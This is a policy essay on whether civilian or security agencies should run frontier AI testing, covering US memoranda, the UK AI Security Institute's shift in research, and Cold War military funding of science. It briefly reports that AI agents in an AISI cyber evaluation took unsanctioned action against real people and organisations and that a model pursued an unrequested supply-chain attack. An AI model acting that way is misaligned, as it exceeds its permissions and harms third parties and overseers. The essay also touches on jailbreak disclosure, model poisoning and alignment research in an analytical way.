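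The comparison is closest when a model finds flaws in ordinary software, because the government then faces the same choice between disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret, only more often. Healey and Daniel expect a flood of such discoveries and want the process changed. The government has also set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that passes flaws found by AI to software makers through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the Department of War helps run it, so a security agency's involvement does not always mean that flaws are kept secret.

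With flaws in the models themselves, people often disagree about whether a behaviour is a flaw at all. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) therefore proposes a reporting system that refers to each model's stated purpose and the range of uses its developer considers valid. Companies' own rules also vary. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that more than 80% of the policies it checked on data poisoning and model extraction accepted reports of them, but that companies excluded some other model flaws relatively often.

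Repairs work differently too. A patch can remove a software bug completely, while retraining a model may only make a bad answer rarer, and a reworded prompt may bring it back. But a developer that runs its model on its own servers can change the safeguards for all its customers at once, whereas a hospital with faulty software has to install the patch itself.

Agencies would also gain less from keeping many of these flaws secret. An agency that can already get an American model with reduced safeguards has little use for a secret way around the model's refusals. It would gain more from a method of hijacking a foreign government's AI agents. If a model is found to help people make pathogens, the agency and the safety researcher both want the developer to fix it, and they will mostly disagree about who else should be told. The conflict of interest is therefore a stronger argument against giving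 security agencies control over cyber findings than against giving them control over biological ones.

### Civilian brokers also keep secrets

In October 2024, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to make leading AI systems misbehave during a two-day exercise run by NIST and the non-profit Humane Intelligence. NIST never published the results, reportedly because of political pressure (The Decoder, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*). Supporters of a civilian broker expect a body like NIST to publish this kind of study.

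Developers impose secrecy as well. A broker that depends on their goodwill may have to sign confidentiality terms to get a model, though a responsible broker would withhold instructions for making a weapon anyway. Outside pressure can loosen confidentiality terms. Anthropic tightly controls reports of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks, but anyone can report a cyber jailbreak in Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement and may publish it after coordinating the timing with the company. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* attributes the difference to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risks.

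Supporters of an open broker therefore need to secure legal protection for it as well as a civilian parent. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, notes that only Congress can establish and fund an independent testing authority. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal for independent assessment and published criteria for choosing the organisations that get early access to models. A law could also require the broker to publish a summary of every evaluation by a fixed date and explain any omissions. But developers could then refuse to submit their models, unless the law also gave the broker the power to compel access, which the Ada Lovelace Institute wants a British regulator to have.

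## The case for a civilian broker with a separate classified track

A civilian broker can sign the agreements with developers and publish most of its results, stating a reason when it withholds any. On a separate classified track, specialists with security clearances can test for a short list of dangers, such as help with nuclear weapons.

The best argument for housing the broker in a security agency is that only cleared people can judge some of a model's answers. This design sends only the work that requires clearance to the classified track. A study of bias in hospital software needs no clearance, so the civilian side would do it openly.

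### How the United States divided the work in 2024

The United States adopted much of this design in October 2024, when President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, became the government's main contact for AI developers and led most of the unclassified testing, while other agencies did the classified testing. Developers took part in both voluntarily.

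| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | US AI Safety Institute | NSA |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department | Energy Department, mainly through the agency that runs the nuclear-weapons programme |
| Chemical and biological weapons | US AI Safety Institute | Three agencies, including the institute, had 210 days to write a plan |
| Models acting on their own | US AI Safety Institute | None assigned |
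| Bias, privacy and free expression | US AI Safety Institute, "as appropriate" | None assigned |

The Energy Department had the most detailed instructions. It had to develop a way to test models using secret nuclear-weapons data and finish its first evaluations within 30 days of receiving a model. Its testers would test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning.

The plan for chemical and biological tests had to address how to stop anyone from mistaking them for weapons development. Secrecy has a drawback here even for the security agencies, because a government that secretly asks a model how to spread a pathogen can look to other countries as if it wants to spread one.

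Any agency that ran or funded safety tests had to give the institute the results within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If an agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer. These rules kept the civilian institute informed about work it did not run, but security agencies still judged the models they wanted for their own missions.

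The National Science Foundation had to share computing power and data with universities, non-profits and independent researchers, but the testing provisions did not entitle them to use the models that the institute received.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

In November 2024 the institute set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to develop tests together and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, in which testers play the attacker.

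Few people understand both language models and chemical weapons. CAISI's agreements with developers allow evaluators from other agencies to join its tests, and these evaluators give feedback through the taskforce. A developer can therefore deal with one civilian body and still have a weapons chemist from a national laboratory examine its model.

This can work without the chemist's agency taking over the test, but the taskforce can affect what the civilian body studies. The subjects NIST lists for the taskforce all concern national security or public safety, including conventional military capabilities, and agencies that lend staff and equipment will expect work on their own priorities in return.

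### What remains in force

President Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance" in June 2026. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires defence and intelligence agencies to get the most capable models to their staff quickly. It does not divide testing between civilian and security agencies as the 2024 memorandum did. The War Department, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence must write standard methods for testing AI used in national security. The new memorandum does not mention CAISI and is not addressed to the Commerce Secretary, who received the 2024 memorandum.

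NSPM-11 omits this partly because it covers the AI that security agencies use themselves. But the rescission ended the duty to share test results with the civilian institute, and NSPM-11 did not replace that duty.

Another order from June 2026, Executive Order 14409, set up a classified review of models' hacking ability. Participating developers can give government evaluators up to 30 days with a model before other chosen organisations receive it, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The order therefore creates a classified track for evaluating hacking ability, but it doesn't restore the rest of the 2024 design.

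Neither CAISI's voluntary agreements nor the Commerce Secretary's decision to make CAISI the industry's main contact depended on the memorandum. The taskforce's position is less clear. It had participants from more than ten agencies in May 2026, but a month later Trump rescinded the memorandum it had been carrying out.

### Rules to keep the classified track small

A two-track broker needs a written list of what officials may classify, because dividing the tests among agencies does not settle which results the public may see. The 2024 memorandum named subjects, which are too broad. "Cyber", for example, covers both a working attack on a power station and the finding that a model fails most beginners' exercises. A better list would name kinds of information, such as working attack methods, weapons instructions and intelligence about particular groups, and leave everything else open to the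 public.

Reviewers also need a deadline. Under NSPM-11, two White House officials review the new testing methods before publication, with no time limit, so a reviewer can block a document by never answering. If the broker could publish after, say, 30 days without an answer, silence would no longer block publication. But hurried reviewers might then classify anything they had not had time to read, so the broker also needs a way to appeal.

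The right to appeal a classification should belong to a named person, because an agency can easily leave a general right unused. The broker's director is the obvious choice, since the director can read the result and knows what outside researchers would lose without it. The official who hears the appeal should not come from the agency that classified the result or from one that wants to use the model. The testing provisions of 2024 included no appeal.

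The broker should publish an unclassified summary of each classified result. In 2024 the institute and the Energy Department each had to report to the President at least once a year on what they had found, whether it needed fixing and how good their methods were, but neither had to publish the report. A public version could cover the same subjects for each model and add how long the testers had and whether the safeguards were on during testing.

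A tester can publish detailed results without releasing its questions, as a recent chemistry benchmark shows. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI developed it with CAISSI and tested about 30 frontier models. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. They usually answered even the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. Scale published these findings but withheld the test data so that models could not learn it in advance.

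DualChem was not a classified test, and some summaries would be riskier to publish, such as one naming the model most helpful with nerve agents. The broker could delay that summary until the developer fixes the problem.

Finally, the two tracks need separate budgets. Secure rooms and cleared staff are expensive, and in a shared budget an urgent request from an intelligence agency will usually be funded ahead of a long study of bias. CAISSI has little money to spare. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

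### Outside assessors and public criteria

In October 2026, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposed changes to the classified cyber review. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. "Trusted partners" are the organisations that may receive such a model before its general release. Liu objects that the NSA both helps to set the threshold and decides which models pass it.

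She wants the testing done by federally funded research and development centres, which are non-profit research organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that work mainly for a government sponsor. The agencies would still write the benchmarks. The War Department would then assign each submitted model to a centre, and the developer would give the centre access directly. The centre would test the model in an isolated environment, keep full logs and report one of three results for each standard: "exceeds threshold", "does not exceed threshold" or "undetermined". The NSA's director would still make the final decision, but an inspector could later compare it with the centre's report.

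The Federation of American Scientists estimates the cost at roughly $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. Even the low end of the first-year estimate is three times CAISI's annual budget.

The centres would be independent of AI developers, because the government pays them and their contracts limit outside work, but much less independent of security agencies. The War Department sponsors the four centres Liu suggests and would fund the tests, and such centres must disclose their activities fully to their sponsor. Their reports would be classified, and Liu's reporting step includes no public version. The proposal would therefore do more to prevent mistakes inside government than to inform anyone outside it. Publishing the three-grade result for each model would be an easy way to improve it.

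Liu's second recommendation could help outsiders more. NIST would consult the NSA and the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA, take public comments and publish criteria for selecting trusted partners by what they do. She points to a cyber-defence partnership that CISA founded in 2021 without clear membership criteria. The first members were mostly large cloud and security companies, and CISA's advisers later asked it to explain how others could join.

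The trusted-partner scheme exists mainly to protect critical infrastructure, so public criteria might still exclude safety researchers. But researchers would at least know why, and could use the comment period to argue that independent testing should qualify.

To strengthen the civilian side, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* suggests that the Commerce Department sponsor a research centre of the same legal type. CAISSI could then get expert help from a laboratory that did not answer to the War Department.

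### What stops the classified side from taking over

All these rules are vulnerable because the President controls both the civilian and the security agencies. The 2024 division of tasks lasted less than 20 months before a new president cancelled it. The administration also halted CAISI's reports, and the only person to defend the centre is an acting director who also runs its parent institute.

A classified track can also grow without anyone abolishing the open one. Officials might classify one more finding, then move a few of the best testers to cleared work. A developer might send its reduced-safeguard model only to the secure facility. Each decision could be reasonable, but together they might leave the civilian side with little to publish after two years.

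Amos Toh of the Brennan Center sees a similar shift in the administration's choice of leaders for its Super Intelligence Force. He told the Associated Press that the administration is treating model safety as a security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. The force has 120 days to recommend policy on subjects including cyber-security and biosecurity, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

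Supporters of two tracks can answer that a fully open broker would be just as exposed to political pressure, since a White House that can silence a civilian agency could do so without a classified track. A classified track may even make a general halt to publication harder to defend, because if officials call a report dangerous, the broker can move the dangerous pages to the classified side and ask why it may not publish the rest.

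A law would protect the open side better than a memorandum, especially if it required public summaries instead of leaving publication to the centre's director, as the AI Security and Innovation Act would.

Even a good law depends on officials to carry it out. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and proposes a clearinghouse of private auditors partly for this reason. It would also help if someone outside the executive held the test results and had the right to publish them. DualChem's results, for example, came out through Scale months after the government's own reports had stopped. Developers could keep a similar right in their testing agreements, though they may not want to publish unfavorable results about their own products.

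### Four points of dispute

Supporters of security housing, an open civilian broker and a two-track broker disagree about four things:

- **Agenda:** how much of the broker's time goes to harms that involve no attacker, such as bias or a model that ignores its instructions.
- **Secrecy:** who decides that a result should stay unpublished, and whether anyone can challenge the decision.
- **People:** whether a researcher needs a clearance or a particular nationality to take part.
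- **Depth of access:** whether developers give civilian testers the same versions of a model as security agencies, and for as long.

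## Did the UK institute's research narrow after it was renamed?

AISI is one test of the dispute over agenda because its name and stated remit both changed on 14 February 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* called the change "a significant shift in the institute's mission" and predicted that AISI would concentrate on cyber threats. But Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities AISI's staff had "always focused on".

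AISI's publications mostly support Kyle's claim that its work would not change. But he removed bias from the remit, and AISI keeps some of its work secret, including its work with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory.

### The remit before and after

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four subjects for the institute to test. "Dual-use capabilities" were those a malicious user could exploit, such as hacking, chemistry, biology and large-scale disinformation. "Societal impacts" included biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy, psychological harm and effects on democracy. The other two subjects were how well safeguards withstood attack and whether people could lose control of a model. For the societal tests, the government planned to build on work by organisations including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

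From the start, ministers put "both AI safety and security" in the institute's scope and promised to draw on expertise from the defence and national-security community. They argued that only governments could run national-security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge. The advisory board already included people from national security, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

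In February 2025, Kyle excluded bias and freedom of speech from AISI's remit and gave the institute a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. He named the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) and the NCSC as security partners.

The press release said the institute "will" work with Dstl. But Kyle wrote in his letter to the chair of the Commons science committee that AISI's scientists were already working closely with Dstl to assess what models can do in dual-use science. The renaming therefore probably did more to publicise this tie than to create it.

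Kyle told Parliament that his department dealt with bias in other ways. It ran the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported work on reducing bias and discrimination, and a programme on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that organisations adopt AI safely. The department was abolished in July 2026, and responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office with AISI, according to the UK government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. The assurance work may have moved too, but the fact sheet mentions neither programme. The Office for Equality and Opportunity left the Cabinet Office in the same reorganisation.

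The AI Security Institute (AISI) published a new research agenda three months after it was renamed. *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Bias is not one of them. But societal resilience was new in 2025, and it covers overreliance on AI, unreliable answers that damage health, job losses, and AI agents that destabilise markets.

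Under its agenda, AISI chooses its subjects partly by whether they could cause "severe and widespread harm or pose threats to national security". This lets it study harms that involve no attacker, as long as they are large. A hospital tool that ranks some ethnic groups too low might not qualify if only a few hospitals used it.

### What AISI published

AISI listed 97 posts on its blog between February 2024 and 26 October 2026, 25 from before the renaming and 72 from after. The table puts each post in one group, based on its title and one-line summary. Research on safeguards against misuse counts as misuse. A tool or plan about one subject counts under that subject. Plans that cover several subjects go in the last row, along with partnerships, grants and news.

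| Subject | 2023 plan | May 2025 agenda | Posts before | Posts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse: hacking, weapons, crime, attacks on safeguards | Dual-use capabilities; system safety and security | Cyber misuse; dual-use science; criminal misuse; safeguards | 2 | 20 |
| Models acting against their users' or developers' wishes | Loss of control | Autonomous systems | 1 | 17 |
| Effects on people and society | Societal impacts, including bias | Societal resilience; human influence | 1 | 7 |
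| General tests, methods and software | Science of evaluations | Science of evaluations; drawing out models' full abilities | 11 | 14 |
| Partnerships, grants, broad plans and news | | | 10 | 14 |

Without the last row, posts on misuse rose from 2 of 15 (13%) to 20 of 58 (34%). The share on models acting against people's wishes rose from 7% to 29%, and the share on people and society from 7% to 12%. The share on general tests and methods fell from 73% to 24%. This is roughly the pattern to expect from a young institute that first builds its tools and then reports what it finds with them.

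The figure for people and society before the renaming is based on one post, a study of whether people want AI to be more human-like. If one more early post were counted in that group, the group's share would have been 13% before the renaming, compared with 12% after it. The numbers are too small to show that this research grew, but there is no sign that it shrank.

No blog post from either period mentions bias or discrimination in its title or summary. A broad post, such as the February 2024 overview of AISI's tests, could still cover bias in its text, but bias was clearly not a main subject of the blog before Kyle excluded it. When Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the exclusion, he was therefore probably defending work that the government had promised in 2023 more than work that AISI was already publishing.

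The post counts don't measure effort, since one post may describe a week's work and another a two-year study. The blog also leaves out some research. For example, the AI Security Institute's separate publications list has a 30 May 2026 entry on alignment that matches no blog post.

Secrecy is a more serious problem. AISI lists dual-use science among its six areas but leaves all details of that work out of its agenda. It says its research is too sensitive for it to publish the full scope of its methods and aims. Only two of the 72 later posts are mainly about biology or chemistry, and both appeared on 26 October 2026. Some results appear in broader reports. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists biology and chemistry among the subjects of AISI's first trends report.

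Dual-use science is also where AISI works with Dstl, a defence laboratory. If Dstl were changing AISI's priorities, the blog would be a poor place to look for evidence. AISI could make the question easier to answer, without revealing its methods, by publishing how much staff time each area receives, with a single total for secret work.

### Research on people, society and alignment after the renaming

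Since the renaming, AISI has repeatedly studied how models influence ordinary people. In September 2025 it published a study of whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, and in December its research on how AI models persuade people appeared in *Science*. In April 2026 it reported that the way people phrase their messages affects how readily a model flatters or agrees with them. In June it released RealityTest, which checks in five languages whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked.

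AISI's programme on human influence studies persuasion, the emotional bonds people form with chatbots, and whether AI advice on health, relationships and careers leaves people better or worse off. A security agency might want the persuasion research because a hostile state could use AI for propaganda, but that doesn't explain the rest of the programme.

Other projects are further from security. In February 2026 AISI published a pilot study, done with the government's Future of Work Unit, of how much AI increases workers' productivity. Jobs were among the subjects Birtwistle wanted studied. When AISI introduced its societal resilience team, it mentioned chatbots that had influenced young people toward self-harm and schools where AI tools were undermining learning.

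Alignment research also continued. In March 2025, weeks after the renaming, the AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* listed developers losing control of highly intelligent systems among the risks the institute was working on. Two months later its alignment team wrote that no known technical safeguard is reliable beyond artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The institute's *UK AISI’s Alignment Team* says the team planned to sketch an argument that a system is safe, look for gaps in it, and turn each gap into a problem that specialists in an existing field could solve.

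Security testing can also lead to alignment research. In 2026 AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine AISI cyber evaluation meant to measure hacking ability. AISI published an incident report, and in October it followed this with an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (an attack on a target through software or services it relies on) that nobody had asked for.

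### What the renaming changed and what was already under way

The clearest effect of the renaming is that AISI now publishes more research on crime. None of the 25 earlier posts was mainly about crime, although the 2023 plan mentioned cyber-criminality. Since the renaming, AISI has published posts on how AI may enable future crimes, on child sexual abuse material, and on fraud and cybercrime.

AISI and its government partners wrote a set of requests for technical help to test whether a model will help criminals. One asked how to embezzle from a company without its auditors noticing. Some requests were openly harmful, while others could have an innocent purpose. The team reworded them to make a larger set, ran them on several models, and had another model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. In May 2025 the test was limited to text and a single exchange, and it measured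 whether a model would comply, not whether its answer would help a criminal succeed.

The growth in research on hacking is harder to attribute to the renaming. Seven of the later posts mainly report how well models can hack, and all seven appeared after mid-February 2026, a year after the name changed. By then the models had become much more capable. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks they could complete was doubling every few months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. The institute would probably have published more about hacking even if it had kept its old name. It had already tested models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities in May 2024, before the renaming.

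The table also counts two posts as "after" the renaming that mostly reflect decisions made before it. AISI published its benchmark for models that copy themselves, and a paper on how to test controls on AI agents, within about three months of the renaming, so its researchers almost certainly started both projects earlier.

Security agencies can also influence the research without changing the list of subjects. AISI works with the NCSC and LASR to identify how AI could enable a serious cyberattack. It then works out which abilities a model would need for such an attack and builds tests for them. Partners who help choose the scenarios therefore help decide what AISI measures. If they worry mostly about attacks on power stations, for example, AISI may build fewer tests for the cheap scams that affect more people.

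The partners' input could be useful expertise or steering, and the published record isn't enough to tell which. Only two of the 72 later summaries mention the NCSC, and none mentions Dstl or LASR. To find out how much the partners shaped the tests, an auditor could compare the scenarios AISI's own staff proposed with those AISI adopted after meeting the partners.

### Who has led the institute

Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* described the September 2025 appointment of Adam Beaumont, formerly of GCHQ, as a sign that AISI's focus on national security was becoming permanent. Beaumont replaced the founding director, Oliver Ilott, who had become interim head of AI at the parent department.

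Beaumont left in August 2026 and returned to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). An interim director who expects to go back to an intelligence agency has some reason to favour work the agency values. But six of the seven later posts on people and society appeared while Beaumont was in charge. Some of that research must have started before he arrived, so the posts suggest at most that he let it continue.

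Henry de Zoete has been the institute's director since August 2026. He advised the prime minister on AI in 2023 and 2024, when he led the institute's creation, and had earlier co-founded a company that switched households to cheaper energy suppliers. His UK government biography, *Henry De Zoete*, lists no job at a security agency. Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. He was head of safety in the taskforce that became the institute, and later led its technical research and evaluation teams, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*.

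Two people who helped to build the institute before it was renamed now hold senior posts. But the director's duties still include security work. According to the AI Security Institute's job advertisement, *Director AISI*, the director leads its engagement with the national-security community and shares leadership of the institute with the chief research officer. A director from business or politics must therefore deal with the security agencies as Beaumont did, though probably with fewer contacts inside them.

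### What outside academics received

AISI's grants to outsiders also began before the renaming, with an October 2024 scheme for systemic safety. This field concerns the effects of AI on the systems and institutions that use it. AISI announced 20 awards in April 2025, under its new name. The maximum grant was £200,000, so the awards would total at most £4 million.

The next scheme, the Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 with the same maximum grant. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* lists the fund's aims as protecting critical industries, preventing misuse and keeping AI systems under human control. An economist studying how AI affects poor households might have had a reasonable case under the first scheme but a harder one under the second. However, AISI did not limit the money to British citizens.

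Much more money went to alignment. In February 2026 AISI announced the first 60 projects funded by its Alignment Project and said new partners had brought the total to £27 million. If the first 60 projects received all of it, the average grant would be £450,000. Partners contribute part of the total, so it does not measure AISI's own spending. Applicants must work on one of two problems described in AISI's *Our priority research areas*: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, or designing systems that do not attempt them. Neither problem requires a human attacker, although AISI describes the dangers as risks to "collective security".

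These grants do not seem to have given academics much access to models. The headline terms of all three schemes include money, but not access to unreleased models or models with reduced safeguards. AISI's own staff, by contrast, can fine-tune some companies' models through what it calls "privileged access". Grantees can still do theoretical work or study models whose weights anyone can download. But to test whether a new safeguard works on the latest closed model, they have to persuade its developer to allow the test, or wait for the public version and accept its limits.

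In 2023 the government complained that the development of advanced AI was "too often kept out of reach of academia and civil society" and promised to help them take part. AISI has mostly done this with grants and free software. Some grantees may have arranged access to models privately, and AISI could show how common this is by publishing how many outside researchers used a restricted model each year.

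### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is a useful comparison because Kyle intervened there more directly, telling it in 2025 to focus on defence. The institute's chief executive later resigned, and employees said that the whole leadership needed to change, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). Kyle left the department in the September reshuffle, but the institute still looked set to continue with defence work. The pressure over defence may not have caused the resignation, since employees also had complaints about the leadership.

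The Turing's status as a charity should have made it better able to resist Kyle than AISI, which was a team inside his own department. It had more trouble, perhaps partly because its programme was much broader and a focus on defence threatened more of it. The government had created AISI to test dangerous capabilities, so a stronger emphasis on security required few of AISI's researchers to change what they did.

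The two cases may also be connected. Under the 2023 plan, AISI would build on other organisations' research on society, including the Turing's. In 2025 Kyle told AISI to leave bias to others while pushing the Turing towards defence. If the Turing's fairness researchers lost funding or staff as a result, British research on bias could have shrunk without any change in AISI's output. This could be checked by counting the Turing's projects on fairness and on defence before and after Kyle's intervention, and by asking the researchers who left where they went.

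## How military funding shaped research after 1945

AISI has had its new name for less than two years and keeps part of its work secret, so its record provides only a little evidence of how security agencies influence research. The record of American science after the Second World War is longer and fuller. Military and nuclear agencies paid for nearly all university physics in the decade after the war, and the Navy was the main funder of oceanography for even longer. These agencies rarely told scientists what to conclude, but historians disagree about whether the money changed what scientists studied.

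### How the Navy and ARPA funded universities

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, showed that thousands of scientists could be organised around a military goal to do both fundamental and applied research, according to Understanding Society's *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017). The United States kept much of this arrangement in peacetime. Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* reports that Congress authorised a new Office of Naval Research (ONR) in 1946 to "plan, foster, and encourage scientific research".

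A university scientist would send the Office of Naval Research (ONR) a proposal, and a programme manager would decide whether to pay for it. Melbourne Briscoe, an oceanographer who was funded by ONR and later worked there, writes that managers were told to find the best people, fund them "without hassle" and let them do what they wanted. But ONR first chose the broad fields it would fund, which for the ocean were geophysics and physical oceanography, the study of properties such as currents and temperature. A scientist studying currents could therefore truthfully say that the Navy had never given him an order, while a marine biologist at the same institution might have struggled to get a grant.

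The Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. ARPA became a major funder of university computer science.

By the late 1940s the federal government was spending about $1 billion a year on research and development, mainly through the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), according to Daniel Kevles's *Cold war and hot physics*. The Korean War then raised this spending permanently. Defence-related agencies supplied 96% of the money for basic physics at universities in 1949 and 98% in 1954, according to calculations by the historian Paul Forman, cited in Kaiser (2020). These figures include the AEC, which was civilian in name but ran the nuclear-weapons complex.

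Congress created a civilian funder, the National Science Foundation (NSF), between those two dates, but the defence share still rose because military budgets were growing so fast. Total spending on basic physics had grown 25-fold in the 15 years from the eve of the war. The physicists Phelps and Pollard wrote in *Physics, physicists, and security* (1956) that a high proportion of American physicists' working hours had been related to national security for 15 years.

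Defence is still the main source of public research money in the United States. It provided $78 billion in 2016, according to ITIF (2019), a technology-policy institute in Washington.

### Did military money divert physics?

In his 1987 article *Behind Quantum Electronics*, Forman argued that military money had turned American physics towards devices and techniques. *The politics of big science in the Cold War*, by Zuoyue Wang, quotes Forman's verdict that physicists had only "the illusion of autonomy". Forman called the effect on research "distorting", a word historians still argue about, according to an essay in Berfrois.

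The early history of the laser illustrates what he meant. In the late 1950s ONR asked Charles Townes, one of the laser's inventors, to organise a conference on technological uses of quantum resonances, the fixed frequencies at which atoms and molecules absorb and emit radiation. ONR's scientists thought these techniques were revolutionising microwave technology. Townes formed a committee from some of the main American research organisations, and it named the 1959 meeting "Quantum Electronics–Resonance Phenomena". According to Physics Today, the name placed the subject on the border between physics and engineering.

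ONR offered physicists a meeting about the part of their work that it found useful, without ordering anyone to change fields, and the physicists gave that part a name. All the armed services then provided money. *How the military responded to the laser*, in Physics Today, quotes a contemporary observer who could find "scarcely an Air Force, Army [or] Navy agency" that was not supporting laser research or talking about it. Companies considered most civilian uses of lasers too risky to pay for, so the military also strongly influenced which types of laser they developed further.

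Kevles replied to Forman in 1990 that there was no "truer" physics from which the military had diverted physicists. In his account, physics flourished and diversified with defence money, and particle physics grew along with the kinds of electronics the armed services wanted. According to Wang, Kevles also thought that most physicists welcomed the arrangement.

Research at Stanford University partly supports Kevles's view. ONR paid for the university's first four linear accelerators, which drive electrons to high energies along a straight line. The physicist Robert Hofstadter used one to study how electrons scatter, which was fundamental physics with no obvious naval use, and won a Nobel Prize for the work in 1961.

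Kevles is right that nobody can say what physicists ought to have studied. Without defence money, many of them would not have been physicists at all, since the number of physics doctorates grew about twice as fast after the war as the number in all other fields combined. But a patron can change the mix of subjects even if no mix is correct. Physicists' contentment also proves little, because a generous grant can make a person happy to change subject. Forman's funding shares establish who paid, but not what physicists would have done with money from someone else. A comparison with physics in countries that had smaller military budgets would be better evidence for either side.

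In *The Cold War and American Science* (1993), a study of MIT and Stanford, Stuart Leslie argued that the armed services' needs shaped the universities' laboratories and courses, and so the problems that a generation of students learned to think important. If so, the influence could continue long after a grant ended, because the students became professors. MIT's budget and enrolment grew roughly exponentially in the two decades after the war, and for the first time the university had more full-time graduate students than undergraduates.

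More recent historians have tended to find that funders had less control over what researchers concluded than over what they studied. *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War* (Heyck and Kaiser, 2010) gives the example of the Refugee Interview Project, a military-funded study whose researchers concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe. Scholars also used game theory, which had developed as a tool for studying war, in peace studies and evolutionary biology.

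### What the Navy's questions left out

The best evidence that a patron can leave important questions unasked comes from oceanography. *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says the Office of Naval Research (ONR) was the field's only patron in the United States for several decades. Briscoe says this was true only for the first few years after the war, and that ONR was the major funder after that. Naomi Oreskes argues in *Science on a Mission* (2021) that the Navy's money produced both important knowledge and lasting "domains of ignorance".

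Military funding produced considerable knowledge. The Navy paid for maps of undersea ridges and trenches because it needed to know where they were. It did not care why they were there, but the maps helped scientists towards the theory of plate tectonics. The Navy also needed to understand the thermocline, a layer where water cools quickly with depth, because it affects sonar. To explain the thermocline, oceanographers had to work out how deep water circulates around the world. According to Watkins and Ohnesorge's review of *Science on a Mission*, almost everyone else had ignored this question.

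The ignorance became obvious when the Cold War ended and military funding fell sharply. Oceanographers who had spent their careers on underwater sound looked for a new purpose, and some proposed to measure global warming with a project called Acoustic Thermometry of Ocean Climate. They would send loud pulses across an ocean and time them over several years. Sound travels faster in warmer water, so shorter travel times would mean that the water had warmed.

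Marine biologists and members of the public objected that the noise might harm whales and other marine mammals. The objection surprised the oceanographers, who had no credible evidence to answer it. They knew a great deal about how sound moved through the sea but very little about how it affected the animals there, and they had few professional ties to the biologists who might have helped. Political pressure forced them to study the effects on marine mammals before going ahead.

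The Navy paid for research on sound because it needed sonar, and for decades it had little reason to pay for biology. Oreskes points out that this also discouraged research into the harm that the Navy's equipment did to marine life. Nobody had to suppress a finding or forbid a study. A security agency that uses a frontier model would likewise have little reason to pay for research into the harm its use might do.

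Briscoe strongly disagrees with Oreskes. He says that while at ONR he funded several studies of acoustics and marine mammals, and that ONR did not direct them "in the slightest". This counts against any claim that the Navy ignored the subject completely. But if ONR commissioned the studies only after the public had objected, they fit Oreskes's account quite well.

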